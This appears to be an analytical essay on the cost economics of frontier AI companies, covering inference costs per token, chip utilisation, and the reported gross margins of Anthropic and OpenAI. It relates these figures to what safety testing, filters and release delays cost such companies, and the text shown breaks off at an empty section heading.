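# Does frontier AI have the economics of software or of heavy industry, and what does the answer mean for safety spending?

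## Software costs, industrial costs and how to tell them apart

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the most capable general AI models. People who study these companies disagree about what kind of business they run. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so a software firm with enough customers keeps most of the money from each further sale. A heavy industrial firm spends money on every unit it makes, and also on plant that earns nothing while idle. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, lists industry code 7372, which OSHA's *Description for 7372* defines as prepackaged software. That label is odd for a company with $895.4bn of computing commitments, a figure reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term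 compute* (2026).

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) described a cost structure like that of software, with a very large fixed cost to train a model and a low cost to operate it. It inferred a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, a market in which the biggest supplier can undercut everyone else. By 2026, comparisons with heavy industry were easy to find. Joshi (2026), in *AI is becoming a financial engineering business*, argued that AI was turning a software business into a capital-intensive industry, and the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote of "a heavy dose of industrial-era physics". Both views are partly right, but they treat several separate questions about cost as one.

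The answers matter for safety because a company's costs determine how much a test, a filter or a month's delay reduces its profit. They do not determine whether the company will pay. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally obliged to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. (The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down how far the company would bear real costs for safety.) But a board needs to know the price whether it is willing or reluctant to pay.

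### Models, tokens and safety work

Training is the computation that produces a model. A program adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the model predicts its training data well, and developers then train it further to behave usefully. The result is a file that anyone who has it can copy as cheaply as any other file, so in this respect a model looks like software.

Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer requests. A word processor runs on the buyer's machine at the buyer's expense, but a frontier model usually runs on specialised chips that its developer owns or rents, and each request occupies some of them until the answer is finished. Companies bill most of this usage by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model reads or writes. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) defines text tokens as words, sets of characters,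 or combinations of words and punctuation. Longer documents and answers contain more tokens and so require more computation. Companies also need research compute, the computation they use for experiments, training and testing rather than for serving customers.

Three common kinds of safety work are evaluations, red-teaming and safeguards. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, used to judge its risk. For example, testers might give the model a series of simulated computer break-ins and count how many it completes. Red-teaming is a less scripted exercise in which testers try to make the model misbehave, in order to find faults before others do. A safeguard is a protection that runs while the model is in use, such as a filter that screens requests and answers. The cost of evaluations and red-teaming before release does not depend on how many customers the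 model later serves, while the cost of a filter that checks every request grows with the number of requests.

### Marginal, fixed and sunk costs

Marginal cost is the extra cost of supplying one more unit. The OpenStax textbook chapter *7.3 Costs in the Short Run* uses the example of a barber shop that pays $160 a day for its premises and equipment and $80 for each barber. Two barbers give 40 haircuts a day and three give 60, so the third barber adds 20 haircuts at $4 each. The shop is crowded by the time a sixth barber joins, and that barber adds only four haircuts, at $20 each. The marginal cost of a haircut therefore depends on how full the shop already is, and the marginal cost of anything that runs on a limited stock of machines can depend in the same way on how heavily those machines are already used.

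The $160 is a fixed cost, meaning it does not change with the number of units sold. A cost is fixed only over some period. The shop's rent stays the same however many customers come in, but only until the lease expires.

A sunk cost is a cost already paid or owed that no later decision can recover. OpenStax gives the standard advice to ignore sunk costs when deciding what to do next. Suppose a company spends heavily on training a model and then finds a dangerous fault during an evaluation. The training money is gone whether or not the company releases the model, so the company should weigh the revenue it would earn from release against the harm and expense that release could still bring. Before training began, the same sum mattered to the decision because the company could have kept it.

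Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of supplying what was sold, before deducting research and overheads. Operating leverage is how strongly profit responds to changes in revenue. AccountingTools' *Operating leverage definition* computes it as sales minus variable costs (the costs that rise and fall with sales), divided by operating income (the profit from running the business). If a company has an operating leverage of 7, a 10% change in sales changes its profit by 70% in the same direction.

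### A software seller and an airline

Suppose two invented companies each have yearly sales of $100m. The software seller spends $10m on costs that rise and fall with sales, such as payment fees and customer support, and $60m on programmers and offices. The airline spends $30m on costs that vary with sales and $65m on aircraft, permanent staff and other costs that do not. The airline's proportions are realistic. According to *Passenger Airlines Operating Costs, United States, 2019*, about two-thirds of airline operating expenses are fixed, and the trade association IATA (2026) put the industry's operating margin at 7.2% for 2025 and expected 4.1% for 2026.

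Now let sales fall by a fifth at both.

| $ million | Software seller, before | Software seller, after | Airline, before | Airline, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Variable costs | 10 | 8 | 30 | 24 |
| Fixed costs | 60 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| Profit | 30 | 12 | 5 | −9 |

The software seller's profit falls further, by $18m against $14m, because it saves so little when a customer leaves. It is still comfortably profitable, while the airline now loses $9m a year. Operating leverage is 3 for the software seller and 14 for the airline. AccountingTools uses a software company as its example of high leverage, and fixed costs do make up a larger share of this software seller's costs ($60m of $70m, against $65m of $95m for the airline). But the airline has higher leverage because its profit was so small to begin with.

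The difference also shows up in a company's margin of safety, an accounting measure. OpenStax's *3.5 Calculate and Interpret a Company's Margin of Safety and Operating Leverage* defines it as the gap between a company's current sales and its break-even sales. The software seller can lose a third of its sales before it makes a loss, while the airline can lose only about 7%.

If anything, the table understates the airline's loss, since it assumes that managers can cancel flights as customers disappear. According to the accounting guide from Dummies, even the fuel and crew costs of a given flight are fixed, however many passengers are aboard. If the airline keeps to its timetable and only $5m of its costs vary with passenger numbers, it saves $1m, not $6m, and the loss is $14m.

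Charge both companies for safety, starting from the good year. A $2m programme of tests takes a fifteenth of the software seller's profit and two-fifths of the airline's. A check that adds a tenth to variable costs takes $1m from the software seller and $3m from the airline, which had only $5m. A month without any sales costs the software seller $7.5m, a quarter of its profit, and costs the airline about $5.8m, which is more than it earns in the year. (An AI company that holds back a new model usually goes on selling the old one, so a real delay should cost less than a month of no sales at all.)

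### Three tests

Which of these does a frontier AI company resemble? *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economics paper on automation, contains a compact model of an AI supplier that makes a good starting point. The supplier pays a training cost once and then a constant cost for each unit of usage. It trains the model only if

(price − cost per unit) × expected lifetime usage ≥ training cost,

where usage in the distant future counts for less than usage now. Some invented numbers show how safety spending enters. Let training cost $1.2bn, and let a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $4 to serve. Leaving aside the discount for later usage, the supplier must sell 200 million such batches to recover its training cost. A $60m testing programme raises that to 210 million, or 5% more. A filter that adds $1 to the cost of serving each batch raises it to 240 million, or 20% more. At 20 cents a batch,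 though, the filter would be the cheaper of the two.

The model simplifies by assuming that the cost per unit stays constant, training happens once, and the supplier never pays for unused capacity. Each assumption can be tested against data from real companies.

**What does one more request cost?** If it costs almost nothing, the company is like a software company in this respect, and a filter that adds a few per cent to the computation adds almost nothing to the cost. If a request takes a noticeable amount of chip time, the same filter adds a few per cent to the computing cost of every request for as long as the model is in use.

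**How large is the development cost, and how often does it recur?** Steelworks and operating systems are both expensive to create, so the size of the cost is a weaker guide than how long the result earns money before the company must pay for development again. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes training as a one-time fixed cost, but it also cites estimates of about $4.6m for training OpenAI's GPT-3 and more than $100m for its later model GPT-4. Each model may have been trained only once, but OpenAI had to pay for training again, and by these estimates it paid over twenty times as much. Where development recurs, evaluations must too, because a pass for last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

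**How much capacity must the company pay for regardless of use?** Committed capacity is computing capacity that a company has contracted to pay for whether or not it uses it. Utilisation is the share of available capacity that is doing useful work. A company that rents chips by the hour can cut its bill when demand drops, but one with a ten-year contract still owes the money if sales pause and revenue stops. Committed capacity can make testing cheaper when utilisation is low. An evaluation on chips that would otherwise stand idle adds little cost beyond electricity and staff time, because the company owes the rent anyway. When the chips are fully used, the same evaluation displaces paying customers or research.

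A company can easily resemble software on one test and heavy industry on another. The economist Varian observed in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* that a chip factory can cost several billion dollars to build and equip, while one more chip costs only a few dollars to make. In an OpenStax example, a medical-advice website's costs stay nearly flat until it has so many visitors that the owner must buy more computer space. An AI company might likewise have cheap requests, frequent and expensive retraining, and long contracts for chips. Filters would be a minor expense for that company and delay would be a serious one, so classifying it only as software or only as industry would misjudge one of those expenses.

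### A high margin does not mean a low marginal cost

A high gross margin does not imply a low marginal cost, or the reverse, though the two tend to occur together in conventional software. SiliconANGLE described the old software model as having gross margins above 80% and near-zero marginal costs. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. Gross margin also depends on the price, and a firm can charge far above a substantial marginal cost if its product is scarce or its customers cannot easily leave. Gross margin is also an average over everything the company sold, including units it supplied when its machines were half empty.

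Some physical goods have high profit margins. In 2001, Varian cited a report that margins on ink-jet cartridges were above 50%, because people who had bought a cheap printer were then tied to its cartridges. Memory chips need enormous factories, yet the investment firm Wing VC, in *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), reported an operating margin of 76% for the chipmaker SK hynix. Airlines, by contrast, have very low margins, even though carrying one more passenger on a scheduled flight costs very little. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia, whom Dubach quotes in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, blames competition. He says that in businesses with high fixed and low marginal costs, prices almost always fall to marginal cost unless one firm or a small group of firms dominates. He thinks AI computing is heading the same way.

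The 85% margin that Palazzolo discusses in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* does not by itself show that Anthropic's requests cost almost nothing to serve. This matters for safety spending because a high margin can shrink while the cost of serving requests stays the same. Suppose a company sells a batch of tokens for $10 and spends $2 on serving it, a gross margin of 80%. A filter that adds a tenth to the serving cost takes 20 cents out of $8 in gross profit, which is too little to argue over. If rivals then force the price down to $2.50, the filter still costs 20 cents, but the gross profit before paying for it is only 50 cents.

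## What it costs to serve one more request

The first test is whether one more request to a frontier model costs almost nothing, as one more copy of a program does. That depends on how much chip time the request takes and what else the chips could have done in that time. Outsiders can make only rough estimates of both from public figures.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They sit in memory attached to a chip, and the chip has to fetch them before it can calculate with them.

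The system first runs the whole prompt through the model in one parallel pass. Because all the prompt's tokens are already available, the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to all of them. It therefore does a lot of arithmetic per fetch, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast the pass runs. The pass also stores intermediate results for each token, known as the key-value cache, so the system does not have to reprocess the prompt for every word of the answer.

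Writing the answer is slower because the model produces one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to fetch all the model's weights again to do a tiny amount of arithmetic. The limit at this stage is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data out of its memory.

Suppose a chip can fetch 3 trillion bytes and do 900 trillion arithmetic operations a second, roughly the speeds of Nvidia's H100, and it runs a small model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each. Fetching the weights takes about 5.3 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token, at two operations per weight, takes about 0.018 milliseconds. The chip therefore takes about 36 milliseconds to read a prompt of 2,000 tokens and about 2.7 seconds to write an answer of 500 tokens. While it writes, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

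Batching fills that idle time. The system works on many users' answers at once, so that a single fetch of the weights yields one token for each user. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the chip time per token in the simplest case as

chip-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N) ÷ (b × B) and (2 × N) ÷ C,

where N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, b the number of requests in the batch, B the memory bandwidth and C the arithmetic speed. The first term is the fetching time, which the users in the batch share. The second is the arithmetic, which they cannot share. With the numbers above, the two terms are equal at a batch of 300. A single user gets about 190 tokens a second. So does each of 300 users, and the chip time behind each token is 300 times smaller.

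Real systems do much worse than this. The formula leaves out the stored results for each conversation. The chip must also fetch these for every new token, and they mostly differ from user to user, so a long document makes every token of the answer more expensive. Large models also need more memory than one chip has, so operators spread them over many chips, which must exchange partial results at every layer. When Erdil adds these delays, faster serving starts to cost more per token. In one simplified version, serving a large model as fast as possible takes about three times as much chip time per token as serving it as cheaply as possible.

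Arithmetic speed is therefore a poor guide to how many customers a chip can serve. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also compares chips on memory and communication. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, capacity for running AI agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold.

### From chip rent to cost per token

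A company that knows what its chips cost by the hour can find the cost of a token with one division:

cost per token = hourly cost of the chips ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation).

The H100 is an old chip, but its rental price is well documented. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a price of $2.74 an hour in actual deals in mid-October, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53. Hart's *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (2026) reported that AMD's new MI455X chip produced 21,333 tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run). That comes to 76.8 million tokens an hour.

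The newer chip surely rents for more than the H100, so the H100's price is a floor. The $10 an hour figure is a guess at a more realistic price.

| Utilisation | Cost per million tokens at $2.74 an hour | Cost per million tokens at $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6 cents | 13 cents |
| 50% | 7.1 cents | 26 cents |
| 10% | 36 cents | $1.30 |

Halving the utilisation doubles the cost of a token, although the model and the chip are the same as before.

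The throughput figure is higher than a live service would reach. It comes from the "offline" test of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, which supplies all the work at once, so the batches are always full and no customer is waiting for a reply. A live service has to answer quickly and keep spare capacity for busy hours. The calculation also leaves out staff costs. Even so, at the highest cost in the table, a 1,000-token answer comes to about an eighth of a cent.

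### Idle chips and full chips

The formula gives an average cost, and one more request can cost far less or far more than the average.

When the small model is serving 100 users in a batch that has room for 300, one more user adds almost no time, because the chip is fetching the weights anyway. The extra cost is a little electricity. An H100 with its share of cooling draws roughly a kilowatt, so at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about 10 cents an hour, less than 4% of the rent. If the rent includes power, the company pays nothing extra.

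Once the batch is full, another request either slows everyone down or needs a different chip. If no chip is free, the request costs the company the value of the customer or research job it displaces. If the company can rent more chips, the request costs its share of the extra rent.

Frontier companies in 2026 look closer to the second situation. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, that leading companies used about 40% of their computing to serve customers. He expected that share to fall because companies would find research a more profitable use of the chips.

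In an earlier interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that adding $60bn of revenue at Anthropic's last reported margins would take about $40bn of computing, or roughly four more gigawatts of capacity, if its existing chips were fully used. That is about 67 cents of extra computing for each extra dollar of revenue, compared with the 30 cents spent by the invented airline in the previous section.

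Demand rises and falls during the day, so a company that bought enough chips for the afternoon peak could serve a request at night almost for free if those chips would otherwise be idle. But if the company has a long queue of experiments and runs them at night, few of its chips are ever idle, and serving the request takes computing time away from research.

### Cheaper answers and longer tasks

Customers want finished work, and the number of tokens needed to produce it varies enormously. The price of an answer of a given quality is therefore at least as informative as the price of a token.

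Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price per correct answer fell from 40 cents to about 0.05 cents.

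Other estimates vary widely. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* put the fall at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. A year earlier, Epoch AI had found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post, used measured costs per task from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and found that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year before.

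The choice of tasks explains some of this spread. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the price fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in games. Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when that level is new, and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins, and the cost of serving falls more slowly than the price.

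Prices per token have fallen more slowly than the price of a fixed level of ability. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiles prices from 2020 to 2026, including those of 318 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many models and hosts. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and about every 1.55 years for the middle class. Flagship prices showed almost no trend, which Du attributes to reasoning models, whose prices averaged 31.5 times those of other models.

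An answer can become 13 times cheaper in a year even if a token does not. Smaller models come to match older, larger ones, often after training on the larger models' output, and models learn to reach the same answer in fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Epoch AI found that the cost fell only about threefold, which means that the price per token nearly tripled even as the work became cheaper.

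Meanwhile, the work that customers ask for has grown. A reasoning model writes out long reasoning before it answers. An agent carries out a task in many steps and adds the result of each step to a record that the model needs for the next one. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but a system that reprocessed the whole record at every step would have read 2.55 million tokens. Keeping the stored results from earlier steps avoids most of that reading but takes up memory that could have held other users' conversations.

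The philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Epoch AI examines, thinks this cost will last. He argues that recent training methods work largely by making longer outputs useful, so companies must pay for those outputs every time someone uses the model. Adding customers spreads the cost of training over more people, but it doesn't spread the cost of longer outputs. Epoch AI accepts that point but disputes how long the cost stays high for any particular task. If a task costs $50,000 when a model first manages it and the cost falls tenfold each year, it will cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

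Both can be right, since Epoch AI tracks the cost of the same task over time, while Ord looks at the cost of the hardest tasks models can do at each date. A frontier company sells a lot of this harder work, so its cost per request need not fall much even while last year's work becomes very cheap. If a safeguard such as a filter needs only a fixed level of ability, it should become cheaper every year relative to the model it guards. The saving is smaller if the filter has to improve to keep up with attackers, or if it must read every token of ever-longer tasks.

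Benchmarks probably overstate the trend as well. Benchmark questions have known answers, whereas real work often needs retries and someone to check the result. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere.

### What outside hosts charge

Frontier companies do not publish what a request costs them. The prices that independent hosts charge for open-weight models provide some indirect evidence, because these hosts have no development costs to recover. A host's price has to cover chips, power, staff and some profit. Unless the host is selling at a loss, serving the model costs it no more than the price it charges.

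Erdil compared his model with 2024 prices from the hosting company Fireworks, which charged 20 cents per million tokens for Meta's Llama 3 8B and 90 cents for Llama 3 70B. Assuming that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, he concluded that hosts appeared to charge less than twice what they paid in chip rent. If so, chip rent was at least 10 cents per million tokens for the smaller model and 45 cents for the larger one. At the same rent, the 8-billion-weight example above would cost about one cent per million tokens with perfectly full batches, so a real host's cost was at least ten times the ideal. Speed explains part of the gap, as Fireworks was delivering about 400 tokens a second to each user of the smaller model, twice the rate in the example.

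More recently, Patel said in an August 2026 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast that anyone could rent a rack of current Nvidia chips, download the Chinese open-weight model Kimi, offer it on OpenRouter and earn more than the computing cost. This is an analyst's remark unsupported by financial accounts, but it is consistent with Erdil's finding that hosting prices roughly follow chip rents.

Hosting prices for open models are good evidence that serving a capable model costs cents or tens of cents per million tokens, but weak evidence about the cost of serving a particular flagship model from Anthropic or OpenAI. The open models may be much smaller than the flagships, and hosts sometimes cut prices below cost to win customers. The frontier companies may also pay less for chips. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*, from March 2026, noted that Microsoft reportedly supplied OpenAI with computing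 at below-market rates.

### Revenue and cost per megawatt

Patel's figures for the frontier companies don't require knowing a model's size, because he measures by electrical capacity instead of tokens. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he put the cost of computing at $10m to $15m per megawatt per year, and said that Anthropic's revenue had gone "as high as $50 million per megawatt". At that level, computing costs 20 to 30 cents for each dollar of revenue from serving customers.

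The $50m is on the high side. Elsewhere in the interview he gave $30m to $40m as the current level for the leading companies, and more than $60m for Anthropic. All of these are well above the $15m per megawatt implied by his earlier interview, which had $60bn of revenue coming from four gigawatts. The cost per megawatt had risen much less, so Anthropic was getting more revenue from similarly priced capacity, through higher prices, more tokens per megawatt or both. His figures do not separate these.

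They supersede Axios's claim in March that AI companies were in effect losing money on every complex query. The claim had been true of some earlier models. Patel said OpenAI's revenue from GPT-4 did not cover the cost of serving it on Nvidia's older chips.

A filter that uses 5% of the computing on one megawatt adds only the cost of some electricity if it runs on idle chips. If the chips are full but the company can rent more at the ordinary rate, the filter costs $500,000 to $750,000 a year. It costs $1.25m to $2m if the company has to pay the $25m to $40m per megawatt that Patel quotes for SpaceX's ready-built capacity, some of which Anthropic has rented. If no more capacity is available, the filter displaces up to $2.5m of revenue.

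On the first test, a frontier AI company resembles a software company only while it has spare chips. Each token costs a tiny fraction of a cent to serve, and that cost rises as the chips fill up. Once they are full, the same safety filter displaces more revenue the more customers are willing to pay.

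## What the companies' accounts say about margins

Anthropic's share-offering documents replace some of this guesswork with the company's own figures. Anthropic took in $16.3bn of revenue in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's cost of revenue, which is the cost of supplying what it sells, was $2.4bn. That leaves a gross profit of $13.9bn and a gross margin of about 85%. Conventional software companies keep 80% or a little more, so on this measure alone Anthropic looks like a software company.

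Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, somewhat less than the 20 to 30 cents that Patel's per-megawatt figures imply. The company spent all of its gross profit, plus another $693m, on research, sales and administration. Its net loss was much larger, at $80.7bn, but most of it was a paper loss. Anthropic's rising valuation increased the value of the shares it owes to holders of its convertible notes, and accounting rules count that increase as an expense. These half-year figures are provisional because, as Rijo notes, the interim statements are unaudited.

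### From minus 94% to 85%

The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's gross margin in 2024 was minus 94%, meaning it spent $1.94 on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. In December 2025 Anthropic expected a margin of 40% for 2025, ten percentage points below its earlier goal. According to iTiger's *Revenue Soars as Anthropic Lowers Gross Margin Forecast*, the margin fell short because inference on servers rented from Google and Amazon cost 23% more than Anthropic had projected.

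The figures in the filing allow a rough split of 2025 into halves. Kahn reported that cost of revenue rose 135% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, so it must have been about $1.0bn in the earlier period. The annual revenue figure comes from Parekh (2026), an article on the filing in *AI*. If the full-year margin was 40%, as expected, the second-half margin must have been close to 50%.

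| Period | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Cost per dollar of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39bn | $0.75bn | $1.94 | −94% |
| First half of 2025 | $1.16bn | $1.0bn | $0.88 | 12% |
| Second half of 2025 (implied) | $3.4bn | $1.7bn | $0.51 | 49% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3bn | $2.4bn | $0.15 | 85% |

The last increase in margin is surprisingly large. Revenue grew nearly fivefold from one half-year to the next, while cost of revenue grew by only about 40%. Patel's estimates of Anthropic's revenue per megawatt, which roughly quadrupled between his two interviews, are consistent with this. But the 40% margin was a company forecast and the 85% margin comes from formal accounts, and Anthropic may have defined cost of revenue differently in each. Comparing the first halves of 2025 and 2026 is more reliable because both figures come from the same accounts. Between those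 periods, cost of revenue fell from 88 cents to 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

### Where the rest of the computing went

Anthropic's computing bill was much larger than its cost of revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the half-year total. Even if the whole $2.4bn cost of revenue was computing, with nothing for payment fees or customer support, only 27% of the computing bill went on serving paying customers. The other $6.5bn or more paid for training, experiments, testing, the staff's own use of the models and anything the company gave away.

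For the first half of 2025, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 44%, on a total of $2.3bn. The cost of serving customers more than doubled over the year, but the rest of the computing bill grew about fivefold. Both ceilings assume that Anthropic books all the computing behind paid requests as cost of revenue.

Patel thought leading companies used about 40% of their computing to serve customers, well above 27%. He may have counted free users as customers, or had OpenAI in mind as much as Anthropic.

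Kahn wrote that Anthropic spent $9.7bn on "computing and infrastructure costs" for research and development in the half-year. That is more than the company's entire computing expense, so it cannot all have been computing. It was most likely the whole research and development line, including salaries and share awards. Revenue of $16.3bn and an operating loss of $0.7bn imply total operating costs of $17.0bn. Subtracting $2.4bn for cost of revenue and $9.7bn for research leaves $4.9bn for sales, marketing and administration, which is believable for a company of this size and consistent with that reading. If the $9.7bn does cover all research and development, Anthropic probably spent no more than about $6.5bn on research computing and at least $3bn on researchers and other research costs.

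Some commentators avoid the allocation problem by comparing revenue with all computing spending. Parekh calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio in Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, works out at 58 cents for the third quarter. Anthropic returned to an operating loss that quarter, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Sacra warns that the ratio of computing spending to revenue "does not establish a gross margin", because it includes computing that served no customer.

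Before the filing, some outsiders may have underestimated margins by counting much of the computing used for research as a cost of serving customers. In June, PitchBook (2026) used data on Anthropic's computing to estimate a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. That is close to the 45% left after deducting all computing, including research, from first-half revenue.

### OpenAI's 33%

OpenAI's margin looks far worse, but its figures are older. The Information reported a gross margin of 33% for 2025, down from 40% in 2024 and below the company's forecast of 46%. Anthropic was expecting 40% for 2025, so the two margins were much closer that year than comparing 33% with 85% suggests.

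OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07bn and total costs of $34bn, for an operating loss of $20.9bn. The writer Ed Zitron reported the accounts, the Financial Times verified them, and the newsletter capefearadvisors summarises them in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. They appear to be the latest public accounts. PitchBook says that OpenAI filed for a share offering a week after Anthropic's confidential submission in June 2026, but Parekh doesn't expect the offering until 2027.

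A 33% gross margin on $13.07bn of revenue implies that OpenAI's cost of revenue was about $8.8bn. That leaves roughly $25bn of other costs, nearly twice its revenue, so OpenAI would have made a large loss at almost any gross margin. Even at 85%, its gross profit would have been $11.1bn and its operating loss about $14bn.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which supplies most of its computing and owns part of the company, suggest how that computing was used. Microsoft received some $17bn, about half of OpenAI's total costs. Some $7bn of this was counted as cost of revenue, making up about 81% of that category. The other $10bn or so must fall under other costs, presumably mostly research. On these figures, about two-fifths of the money paid to Microsoft was for supplying customers, which is close to Patel's 40%. The estimate is loose because it combines a margin from one report with totals from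 another, and some of the payments may have been for things other than computing.

### How bookkeeping moves the margin

Gross margin depends on which costs a company counts as the cost of supplying customers. Companies book training as research, so they leave it out of this figure, but four other costs are less clear-cut.

Gross margin depends partly on how a company accounts for the cost of serving free users. iTiger describes Anthropic's gross margin as revenue minus the cost of inference for paying customers and other costs tied to sales. That definition excludes the cost of computing for free users, which is perhaps counted as marketing on the theory that some of them will later subscribe. The choice matters more at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to Sacra. The two companies' margins are comparable only if both classify the cost of free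 users the same way.

AI companies also run their models for their own staff. When an Anthropic engineer has the company's model Claude write code for an experiment, the chips do the same work as they would for a customer, but the company would normally book the cost as research because no customer paid for the output.

Cloud companies also keep a share of what customers pay for Anthropic's models through them. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that Amazon, Google and Microsoft bring in over two-fifths of Anthropic's revenue through their cloud marketplaces. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, written before the public filing, explains that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing expense. That share therefore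 does not reduce Anthropic's gross margin.

Idle capacity is the hardest cost to classify. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic has recorded the cost of cloud computing as the capacity became available, whether or not the chips were busy. It still has to decide how much of the idle time to count as a cost of serving customers and how much as research. Take an invented company that pays $100m for chips and earns $180m, roughly Anthropic's proportions. Customers use 25% of the chip time, research uses 55%, and the chips are idle for the other 20%. The company's gross margin depends on how it classifies the idle time, even though its total spending stays the same. If it counts only customers' chip time as a cost of serving them, the margin is 86%. If it divides the idle time between customers and research in proportion to their use, the margin is 83%. If it assigns all the idle time to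 customers, because it keeps the spare chips for their busy hours, the margin is 75%.

When the same chips serve customers by day and research by night, there is no single correct way to divide their cost between the two. If the company charges the night hours to research, serving customers looks cheap, even though the company might not have rented so many chips without those customers.

On Anthropic's real figures for the first half of 2026, every $1bn moved into cost of revenue lowers the gross margin by about six points. The table recalculates the margin under other accounting treatments. Anthropic does not disclose how much the cloud companies keep from the sales they handle, so the rows that include this amount assume that they keep a fifth and that those sales are 40% of revenue.

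| Treatment | Revenue | Costs deducted | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Anthropic reports it | $16.3bn | $2.4bn | 85% |
| Cloud companies' portion removed from revenue | $15.0bn | $2.4bn | 84% |
| Cloud companies' portion counted as a cost of supply | $16.3bn | $3.7bn | 77% |
| All computing counted as a cost of supply | $16.3bn | $8.9bn | 45% |
| All computing and the cloud companies' portion | $16.3bn | $10.2bn | 37% |

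The 45% figure is too low to be a fair gross margin, because it counts experiments that may never lead to a product as a cost of serving today's customers. But it still puts an upper limit of 55 cents per dollar of revenue on the cost of computing for paying customers, however Anthropic divides its computing between customers, free users, staff and idle time.

Temporary discounts can also make a margin look better. The newsletter Analytics Drift pointed out that SpaceX's share-offering document disclosed a reduced rate for Anthropic in May and June 2026, before a full rate of $1.25bn a month. The discount could have saved Anthropic at most $2.5bn, if SpaceX had charged nothing for those two months. Counting 27% of that sum as a cost of serving customers would lower Anthropic's first-half margin from 85% to 81%, and counting all of it would lower the margin to 70%, though the actual effect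 was presumably smaller.

The accounting is about to change. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161bn of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. A company accounts for such a lease more like an investment, as an oil company does for a new well, and spreads its cost over time. If the leases count as finance leases under American accounting rules, part of each payment will appear as interest, which companies deduct after operating profit. Gross margin could then rise even if requests cost just as much to serve.

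### How far the 85% can be trusted

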